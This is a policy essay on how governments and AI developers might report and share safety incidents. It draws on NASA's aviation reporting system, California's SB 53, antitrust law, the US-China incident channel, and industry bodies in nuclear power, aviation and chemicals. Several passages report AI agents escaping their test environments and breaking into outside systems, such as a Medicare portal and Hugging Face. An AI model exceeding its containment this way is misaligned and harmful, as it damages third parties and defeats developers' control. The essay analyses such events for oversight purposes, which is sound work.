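Aviation has the best-known system for learning from near misses, and it began because one airline's warning did not reach another's pilots. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misread the approach to Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. The crew reported it and United warned its own pilots, but no channel existed to warn TWA's. Six weeks later, in December, a TWA crew misread the same approach, descended too early and hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

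The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the running of the programme to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has since received more than two million reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

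A pilot who has made a mistake fills in a form with a detachable strip that carries the pilot's name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the pilot with questions. They then return the strip, stamped with the date, and keep no copy. The rest of the report goes into a public database without details that could identify the reporter. If the report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA sends an alert to the FAA or whoever else can fix it. By its own account, NASA has never revealed a reporter's identity.

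The pilot keeps the strip because it has legal value. FAA regulations bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot filed a report within ten days. The mistake must also have been inadvertent and must not reveal a lack of competence, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the past five years.

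American flying has become much safer since 1976, but it is hard to say how many accidents the reporting system has prevented, because aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment have improved too. NASA cautions that people choose whether to report, so a rise in reports about a hazard does not prove that the hazard has grown. The system's record is strongest on persuading people to report and passing their warnings to others.

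NASA's reporting system would need some adjustment for AI. It protects individuals who describe their own mistakes, while SB 53 requires companies to report incidents. An engineer at a frontier developer who sees an agent escape its test environment has no equivalent place to send a routine, protected report about a near miss. SB 53 does provide for reports from certain employees and exempts them from public-records requests, but whistleblowing against an employer is a much bigger step than filing a routine report.

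### Objections and replies

Critics of reporting schemes doubt that people will report incidents, and the experience of hospitals supports them. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department published *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. Reviewers had searched the records of a sample of patients for harm caused by their care, and the inspector general checked whether the hospitals' own systems had recorded those events. The systems had captured 14% of them. Staff had often not realised that they should report the event.

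There are signs of a similar gap in AI, although the figures come from a lawsuit. California's complaint against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, says the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. The figures suggest that an official who relied on public statements would have known of about a third of the incidents. They do not show that OpenAI broke a reporting duty, because not all of the incidents were successful attacks and few may have met any legal threshold.

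Nobody outside government can yet check how well SB 53 is working. The page for Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which links to the reporting portal, doesn't give the number of reports received, and the law requires no summary until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A count of zero could mean either that no incident met the reporting threshold or that nobody reported the ones that did.

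An authority could rely less on the developer by also taking reports from victims. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, which would include a company that an agent has attacked, but the office must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. A victim's report deserves at least as much attention as one from the developer, since Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI did.

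Lower thresholds would catch more incidents but also bring in more trivial reports. After the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018, Britain's data regulator received about 500 calls a week on its breach-reporting line, and said roughly a third were about breaches that didn't need to be reported. A frontier developer could generate far more reports, given that OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and an office with a few analysts might then overlook an important one.

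The usual reply is to sort incidents by severity. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the sorting of incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. A workable rule might require developers to file a report within days whenever an agent gets into someone else's system, whatever the damage, and a periodic summary of the escapes they contained. The Medicare breach would have required a report within days. NASA's analysts handle about 100,000 reports a year, mostly about minor events, which suggests that a body with the staff to read them can manage the volume.

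Fear of liability is harder to address. OpenAI told investigators about its incidents, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then cited "80 known incidents" when he announced the suit, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation it can prove. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major developer has found. Lawyers at other developers may well conclude it is safer to write less down. SB 53 would not reassure them much. It keeps reports from the public, but its reporting provisions do not stop the attorney general from using them.

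NASA's rules suggest a compromise in which a developer that promptly reports a near miss would be safe from penalties for that event, unless the developer harmed outsiders or hid the facts. Making reporting mandatory would also help candid companies. When KQED looked in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures, and they were criticized while their silent competitors were not. If every developer had to report, a company would no longer stand out for admitting that its agents had escaped. That may be part of why OpenAI now supports mandatory reporting and why, according to Mint, it has offered to propose a way to report incidents to the US federal government.

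## Convening developers and dialogue between governments

Under California's law, a developer reports to the state, and other developers may learn little from the report. An AI safety institute can convene developers so that they hear from each other, and the developers themselves carry out whatever they agree to.

Convening brings developers together, for example to warn each other about a security flaw. In consultation, by contrast, an authority asks developers for their views and then decides alone. Standard-setting produces a text, such as a test procedure, that others can adopt later, whereas developers who meet may write nothing down.

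The most important distinction is between cooperation and collusion, in which competitors make an agreement that benefits them at other people's expense. Observers cannot always tell the two apart by the subject of a meeting. For more than five years, Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen held regular technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. In 2021, the European Commission found that the carmakers had used these meetings to avoid competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, and spared Daimler because Daimler had revealed the cartel.

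### What a convener has to supply

Developers need to believe that the convener is neutral, because a company will not describe a weakness in front of its rivals if it thinks the convener favours one of them. An industry association can be neutral between its members, but they fund it, so the public has less reason to trust it. CAISI is industry's main contact in government. Hatheway considers that role a drawback in testing, but it matters less when CAISI is convening companies.

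The convener also has to keep what it hears confidential, because attackers could use details of an unfixed flaw and competitors could use details of an unreleased product. After California's lawsuit against OpenAI, company lawyers will want to know whether a prosecutor could obtain the meeting notes.

A narrow written agenda helps with both problems. If the topic is how agents escape through services that fetch software packages, engineers can leave with something to fix, and the discussion is less likely to drift towards prices or release dates.

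Finally, developers need a reason to attend. A government can share intelligence about hackers that companies don't have, offer a legal benefit, or warn that a stricter rule may follow if the talks fail. Without such a reason, the most careful developers are likely to come, but those with the most to learn may stay away.

### Four forms of convening

Organisations join the American consortium by signing a cooperative research agreement with NIST. Members have commented on NIST's guidance, but NIST writes and publishes it, so it is hard to identify anything the consortium itself has produced. The missing records that FedScoop noted make this harder. The consortium has hundreds of members, so it can gather opinions on a draft, but no developer would tell that many people about a flaw it has not fixed.

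Drafting of the EU Code of Practice began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. They produced three drafts, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

Developers also met the chairs in separate workshops. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that these workshops gave the companies privileged access. The chairs needed information from the companies, since few outsiders know what a developer can measure during training, but a convener loses some of its neutrality when it meets one side separately.

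Of the four forms, this one has the clearest result. The Code contains detailed commitments, and most leading developers signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act probably explains much of the participation. Its duties would apply from August 2025 with or without a Code, so a developer that did not take part would have left others to decide what counted as compliance. The process was also partly a consultation, because the chairs decided the wording and the Commission decided whether the result was adequate.

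The **Frontier Model Forum** is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes technical papers on subjects such as assessing dangerous capabilities. In March 2025 it announced that all six companies had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, attempts by outsiders to attack or manipulate them, and new abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

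The Forum's small membership makes frank discussion easier, and its members can act on a warning because they run the affected systems. But the agreement is voluntary, and it did not include xAI or any Chinese developer. Members exchange information confidentially, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI promptly warned the others about the flaw its agents used in July 2026, or whether anyone fixed a system as a result.

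**Meetings after the 2026 incidents.** President Trump met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 September, two days after OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaches Add To Safety Fears As Trump Meets Anthropic CEO Amodei* describes it as their first private meeting after months of poor relations. On 29 September the heads of several large technology companies went to the White House to discuss AI and safety, according to the Norwegian newspaper Klar Tale (Skipperø, *KI-ledere møtes for å prate om sikkerhet*, 2026). The companies signed their voluntary accord on independent auditors the same day.

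Chief executives, unlike engineers, can make a promise on behalf of a whole company, but they are less useful for working out how an agent escaped. Developers seem to have done some of that technical work without a government convening them. In mid-September, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

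The White House has since moved towards a more regular arrangement. Trump's AI task force, a group of advisers, met on 12 November. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share information about cybersecurity, and how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. The administration described progress on the standards but did not announce any standards.

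### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits, and judge most others by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition.

Telling a rival how to block a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) seldom raises a problem under this test. A commitment among developers to delay more capable models is much riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that it could look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

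An agreement between competitors can break antitrust law even if its motive is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Government involvement does not remove the risk either. In the 1930s, oil companies bought surplus petrol to support its price, with the knowledge of some federal officials. The court held in 1940 that the officials' approval gave the companies no immunity. An AI safety institute therefore cannot make an agreement between developers lawful just by hosting the meeting.

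Amodei brought this issue to wide attention on 12 September 2026, when he called on the industry to slow down. He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The request may have been broader in private, since Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

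Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He saw the request as a plan to keep new competitors out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Members of Congress have also questioned it, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

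Other critics say developers do not need a waiver. Lehane said OpenAI could discuss safety with Anthropic and Google without one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting".

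Company lawyers have been more cautious than these officials. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason they don't collaborate more. According to the site, the law is too unclear for a company lawyer to let researchers contact their counterparts directly. A March 2026 article on the legal site Lawfare also argued for clearer protection. Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance by the time *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* appeared in 2025.

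Even if Kanter is right about the law, the lawyers may be behaving sensibly. A company faces no penalty for cancelling a technical call unnecessarily, but holding one that turns out to be illegal could lead to years of litigation and triple damages. Companies also have a motive to exaggerate the legal obstacle, because it gives them a respectable reason not to share information. Published guidance would address both the caution and the exaggeration.

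The existing protections cover some forms of cooperation much better than others:

| Protection | Position in late 2026 | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Due to expire in December | Exchange of information about cyber threats, with an exemption from antitrust law | Dangers other than cyber threats; agreements to slow down |
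| Joint statement by the FTC and the Justice Department, 2014 | Guidance | Technical data such as threat signatures and defensive measures | Courts need not follow it; it does not settle questions of pace or release dates |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | In force | Joint research and standards work: courts must weigh the benefits, and ventures that register face single damages | Gives a slowdown only partial protection |
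| Justice Department business review | Available on request | One plan, described in advance | States and private parties can still sue |
| Safe harbour based on market share | Proposed | Collaborations whose members have a small combined share | Probably excludes the leading developers |
| Amodei's waiver | Requested | "Certain kinds of safety conversations" | Which conversations, and who would supervise them |

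The proposed safe harbour is a response to the FTC and the Justice Department, which in February 2026 asked for comments on new guidelines for collaboration between competitors. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) asked them to restore the general safe harbour in the 2000 guidelines, which covered groups with up to 20% of a market, and to allow 25% for joint research. The leading developers together almost certainly exceed both limits. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, proposed a more relevant safe harbour, specific to AI safety and cybersecurity.

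A statement on technical information, modelled on the 2014 statement, would probably be enough for meetings about flaws and incidents. It would be unlikely to protect a cartel, because engineers can share the details of a flaw without discussing what they will sell or when.

A coordinated slowdown is the hard case. A later Lawfare article on coordinated pauses quotes a leading developer as saying it expects it would slow or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. Each company would give up an advantage and need to know that the others had too, so they could hardly slow down without an agreement. But that agreement would also protect them all from competition while it lasted. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether such a deal counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. If a slowdown is justified,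 it would be better for a public authority to set the terms than for the companies to set them under an antitrust waiver.

### Private meetings and open-government rules

American agencies are also constrained by the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which applies when an agency sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders to get its collective advice. The agency must publish a charter, balance the membership, announce meetings in advance, and normally let the public attend and read the papers. Congress wanted to stop companies from quietly steering policy, which is a danger when they know more about the subject than the officials do. But the rules also make it difficult to discuss a flaw that nobody has fixed.

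An agency has several lawful ways to meet in private. It can close part of a meeting to protect trade secrets or classified information. The rules also exempt groups that only exchange facts, or whose members give individual opinions without trying to reach a common position. CAISI could therefore hold a private technical briefing about an escape. If it asked the same people to recommend a national policy on containment, it would probably need a charter and an open meeting.

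The Department of Homeland Security once had a broader arrangement. Its Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council was exempt from the Act, so companies that run power grids and hospitals could plan with officials in private. The department ended the council in March 2025.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act addresses both secrecy and competition law. If the president finds a threat to national defence, the government can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement under its supervision. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, and the advisory-committee rules do not apply. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. To use it for AI, the president would have to regard the danger as serious enough, and Trump has dismissed fears of catastrophe as "a hoax".

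### The international network of institutes

Competition law does not restrict talks between governments, but governments have their own rivalries, and usually no participant can impose a decision. Dialogue is useful mostly because each side learns from it and knows whom to call.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments had announced in Seoul, first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding members were institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Commission. The network's mission statement (2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. In each area the members say what they "plan" to do, but qualify it with "as appropriate"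 or "where appropriate". The statement has no deadlines and no procedure for dealing with a member that does not contribute.

Joint testing has been the network's most concrete work. In the first exercise, in November 2024, institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, mainly to find out whether they would get comparable results. Later exercises tested models in ten languages and, in July 2025, examined agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. Joint testing helps an institute trust a foreign result, which it must do if it cannot repeat the test. But Meta had already published Llama's weights, so the first exercise did not require any member to share what a developer had told it in confidence.

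In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had dropped from their own names earlier that year. It fairly describes the work the members had done together.

AI safety institutes have not settled how much to share with each other. Methods are the easiest to share, because a good test is more useful when everyone runs it. Results are harder, because an institute that tests an unreleased model by agreement depends on the developer's trust and could lose its access if a partner leaked what it found. Some results also show how to carry out an attack. Countries without frontier developers can argue that they should see the results anyway, since their citizens use the same models and bear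 the same risks.

American policy has moved towards sharing less. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to hold new models back from UK AISI, even though Britain is a close ally and a fellow member of the network. The network's mission statement contained nothing Britain could invoke against the request. Similarly, if CAISI had been the first to learn of the Medicare breach, the statement would not have obliged it to tell Australia.

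Other governments want firmer duties. That month, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed a call for governments to report serious incidents to one another. The United States and China did not sign. According to the Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, the signatories also asked the United Nations to consider creating a body that could set standards and verify compliance.

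### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China were building a separate arrangement. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and China then announced that their governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng for trade talks in New York and proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents. The proposal excluded American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described an exchange at the talks as the first AI dialogue (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

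The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, and China confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. They provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The subject is super intelligence in the American text and AI in the Chinese text. The White House expected the next exchange "by November", while China said "in November".

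Those few lines commit the two governments to very little. They do not define an incident, set a deadline for a warning, name the offices that will send and receive it, or limit what either country may build. The Tribune compares the channel with the Cold War hotline of 1963, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for the channel was an agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

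The lower threshold would be more useful for avoiding a crisis. A government that discovers a foreign AI agent in its systems may assume that the other state sent it, even if the damage is slight. An early message that a company had lost control of the agent could prevent that mistake, provided the recipient believed it. But an attacker would have reason to call a deliberate intrusion an accident. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency, which would give each at least some basis for judging the other's messages.

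Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own developers report serious incidents, because it can't pass on incidents it hasn't heard about. The United States has no federal rule requiring this. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese health portal in June, the company could have known for four weeks before anyone in Washington did, and during that time the US government could not have used the channel to warn China.

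The governments said more about the dialogue in November but published little. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech in which Bessent said that the two governments would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel. Sharing methods is a modest goal that two institutes could pursue without revealing a model. The Taiwanese news group UDN then reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a round of talks for 27 November.

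Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington had tightened its technology controls. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. The claim therefore rests on Bessent's account alone, and neither side could easily hold the other to the agreement.

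It is unclear whether the 27 November round took place. In early December the South China Morning Post could not establish the status of the dialogue or the channel. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays the Post's report, adds that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen.

The same article describes a forum in Hong Kong where senior Chinese AI figures rejected a general slowdown. But one of them, Gong Ke, urged the two governments to put the incident channel into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. That is a task for technical staff, and Triolo suggested that existing AI safety institutions could take it on. CAISI's involvement would be awkward because its listed tasks include searching Chinese models for back doors.

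## Does convening prevent more incidents than reporting alone?

Convening probably prevents more incidents than reporting alone, but mainly when the companies that meet have good reports to work from and someone outside the meeting can make them act. No published study appears to compare the two directly. The best evidence comes from nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry, where companies met, filed reports and answered to regulators during the same years. That overlap makes it hard to tell how much the meetings contributed.

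*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and concludes that voluntary safety initiatives can play an important role in governing frontier AI. Simpson, Ortega and Trager chose two industries in which they think consortia were key to better safety, so their lessons describe how such groups succeed, but not how often. The chemical industry is a useful third case because its voluntary programme had mixed results.

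The answer also depends heavily on what "reporting alone" means. Convening easily prevents more incidents than a report that stays in an official's files. It is much harder to show that convening prevents more than a prompt, detailed alert that the authority sends to every company that might have the same problem.

### The argument and its objections

The argument for convening has five premises.

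*Developers' failures have causes in common.* If an accident came from something specific to one company, the others have little to learn from it. American airlines could learn a lot from each other in the 1990s because most deaths came from a few kinds of accident, such as crews flying a working aircraft into the ground.

Companies that use different technology share fewer problems. Startups designing new kinds of nuclear reactor have raised this doubt about the nuclear industry's peer-review body, whose methods were developed for large conventional plants. AI developers train similar models, but each has its own internal systems, and a weakness in OpenAI's systems let its agents out in July 2026. OpenAI says every major developer has found the same problem, though it said so while answering a lawsuit. Developers probably share general weaknesses, such as relying on a person to stop a runaway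 test, more often than specific ones, such as a fault in a particular server.

*A report to an authority does not by itself change what other developers do.* This is true of California's scheme, in which other developers will see only an anonymous yearly summary. But an authority can do more with a report than California chose to. NASA sends warnings about urgent hazards to whoever can fix them, and the workplace regulator's press releases improved safety at firms without their managers having to meet. The premise would be false if an authority quickly shared what it learned and developers acted on it.

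*Meetings bring out details and remedies that reports omit.* The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which brings together US airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies, began with crashes into the ground. Robert Matthews, a government analyst who took part, described the method in AeroSafety World (2007). One team set out the sequence of events in each of ten well-documented accident reports and looked for mistakes and omissions, including some that the reports may not have spelled out. It proposed 106 remedies. A second team assessed whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable, workable in practice and acceptable to the public, and eight projects resulted.

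But all ten reports came from official investigators, so the team did not depend on information that airlines would reveal only in a meeting. A well-staffed authority could have done much of the analysis itself, although it would have known less about what airlines could afford. Companies may also say less in front of rivals than they would to a confidential reporting line. CAST tried to prevent this by keeping members' opinions confidential and letting the owner of sensitive data decide who else could see it.

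*Members act on what they learn.* Four months before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, its owner, Transocean, had an "eerily similar near-miss" on a rig in the North Sea, according to Scientific American's *Safety First*. Because Transocean owned both rigs, neither competition law nor commercial secrecy prevented the crews from sharing information, but the warning still did not prevent the disaster.

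In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, the business scholar Andrew King writes that effective voluntary programmes discipline their members through outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation. The more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. King also lists forums for discussion as one of several requirements.

*Delay, free-riding and collusion do not cancel the gain.* CAST started its first team in autumn 1997 and received the results in November 1998. It began studying turbulence in late 1999, and the resulting projects started only in 2003. That pace may be acceptable for hazards that persist for decades, but frontier developers release new models every few months, so a flaw could cause several accidents before a committee finished its report.

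Free-riding is a problem because a company can benefit from its industry's better reputation without helping to improve it. An association could penalise such members, but King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties it can impose. The antitrust law used against the German carmakers' diesel cartel therefore also makes it harder for companies to discipline one another over safety.

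### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on fixing a shared flaw quickly. Suppose one developer has an accident, and four others have the same flaw. Each of the four has a 10% chance of an accident in any month until it fixes the flaw.

Each developer has a 90% chance of avoiding an accident in a given month. Its chance of avoiding one for three months is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of an accident. If the warning takes three months to arrive, the four developers can expect a total of about 1.1 more accidents. If it takes a week, each developer's chance of an accident is about 2.4%, and the expected total is about 0.1.

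This assumes that each developer has at most one accident and fixes the flaw the day it learns of it. In the last row of the table, two of the developers do not fix it that day.

| How the warning arrives | Who fixes the flaw | Expected further accidents |
|---|---|---|
| After three months | All four | 1.1 |
| At a meeting after one month | All four | 0.4 |
| By broadcast alert after one week | All four | 0.1 |
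| By broadcast alert after one week | Two at once, two after three months | 0.6 |

A broadcast alert that everyone acts on prevents as many accidents as a meeting held on the same day, and more than a meeting held three weeks later. To prevent more accidents than the alert, a meeting therefore needs some other advantage, such as persuading more companies to act or giving them a better fix. In the example, a meeting held after a month that persuades all four developers to act prevents more accidents than an alert after one week that two of them ignore.

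The benefit also depends on how many developers have the flaw. If only one of the four has it, the table's figures for all four acting fall to a quarter of their value, and a meeting of all four may not be worth the engineers' time. A sensible convener would send the alert first, then hold a meeting for the developers who are stuck or have done nothing.

### Nuclear power's peer reviewers

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A panel set up by President Carter had recommended creating it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member ever since.

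Besides holding meetings, INPO sets standards that go beyond the law and sends teams that include staff from other utilities to evaluate each plant. Its reports are confidential, which helps plant staff to speak frankly. According to INPO's own account, printed in a report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, the evaluation results affect what members pay for insurance. NRC chair Ho Nieh called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview with Camacho for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026).

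Nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. In the 1980s a typical plant shut itself down automatically seven times a year, and by 2011 the figure was zero. Over the same period, plants went from producing 63% of their maximum output to 91%, and radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. These figures come from *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, a presentation by a former utility executive (Wallace, 2011). But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows, and INPO and the utilities had to take corrective measures.

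It is hard to know how much of this to credit to INPO. Every utility joined, so there are no American plants outside it to compare. The NRC also changed its own methods. Its *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) credits resident inspectors, immediate notification of serious events, and better analysis and publication of plants' performance, among other changes. Reporting to the regulator therefore improved during the same decades.

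Utilities also had a financial reason to improve, because recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, by an INPO executive's estimate. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT model in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. Any such model depends on assumptions about what utilities would have done without INPO.

The lack of another serious accident is also weaker evidence than it looks, because severe accidents are so rare that even a poorly run industry could go a long time without one. Wallace counts 400 reactor-years of operation at American plants without a major event before Three Mile Island. The fall in automatic shutdowns is better evidence, because they used to happen often enough for a decline to be measurable.

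Compliance with INPO was not purely voluntary either. Some members challenged it in its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more power. Wallace says its pressure can lead a plant to shut down. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

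INPO is therefore good evidence that peer inspection works when insurers and a regulator back it, but only weak evidence that meetings do. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to exchange information is a much smaller undertaking than INPO. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill seems to have understood the difference between such inspection and meetings when it considered INPO as a model for the oil industry. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

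It is unclear whether new reactor companies will join INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another hoped to join as early as this year, and three more left the possibility open. One of those three, Aalo Atomics, said it first needed to know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Many would-be reactor developers are years from producing electricity, so it is too early to call them free-riders. But INPO kept every member for decades in an industry of similar utilities that feared one another's accidents. A group of AI developers would have more varied members from the start.

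### Aviation's safety team

The American government and the airline industry founded CAST in 1997, after a run of crashes. In the 30 months to January that year, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, in which 841 people died. A White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years.

CAST relies on agreement among its members. Each organisation sends senior officials who can commit it to specific actions, and CAST expects every member to support an agreement once it is reached. By October 2007, members had completed 40 of CAST's 65 safety projects. CAST estimated that its work had cut the risk of fatal accidents by 73%.

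The 73% figure came from a model. CAST's analysts scored each past accident for severity and estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of that accident. They then tracked how far members had carried out the projects. The method is reasonable for choosing between projects, but it relies on CAST's estimates of how well its own measures work.

FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports that fatality risk fell 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits the work of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* attributes an 83% fall to CAST's measures alone, which the FAA does not claim. Risk would probably have fallen somewhat without any new effort, because the industry set up CAST after an unusually bad period, and such periods tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

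CAST's history shows how reports and meetings can work together. Aircraft carry an alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Reports from voluntary safety programmes showed that pilots thought some alarms were false or overcautious, and were becoming less responsive to them. Analysts worked out what triggered the unnecessary alarms, CAST developed two measures to reduce them, and pilots then reported fewer. CAST might not have known about the problem without the reports, and the FAA would have had to find a fix and persuade the airlines to adopt it if CAST or something like it hadn't existed.

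By 2018, CAST's members had adopted more than 100 safety measures, and the latest 22 had come from data that airlines and others shared through a joint programme. CAST therefore combined reporting with convening, so it is not evidence that meetings could replace reports.

FAA inspectors also check whether airlines have considered the risks that CAST identified, and can watch an airline more closely if it has not. Airlines adopt CAST's measures voluntarily, but they know that an inspector may ask about them.

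Financial incentives also helped. CAST expected its plan to cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million in accident costs *every* year. It approved only projects that promised a good return in safety for their cost. Companies need little persuading to adopt such measures. AI developers might agree just as readily on a cheap automatic stop for runaway tests, but CAST's success gives little reason to expect them to delay a profitable model.

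### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

The chemical industry comes closest to a controlled comparison. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in the 1980s, the industry's American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. From 1989, all members had to follow the programme's codes on safety and pollution. Many chemical companies were not members, so researchers could compare the two groups.

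For its first decade, Responsible Care had almost no means of enforcement. A member of the association's board described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled any company for falling short when King and Lenox published their study in 2000.

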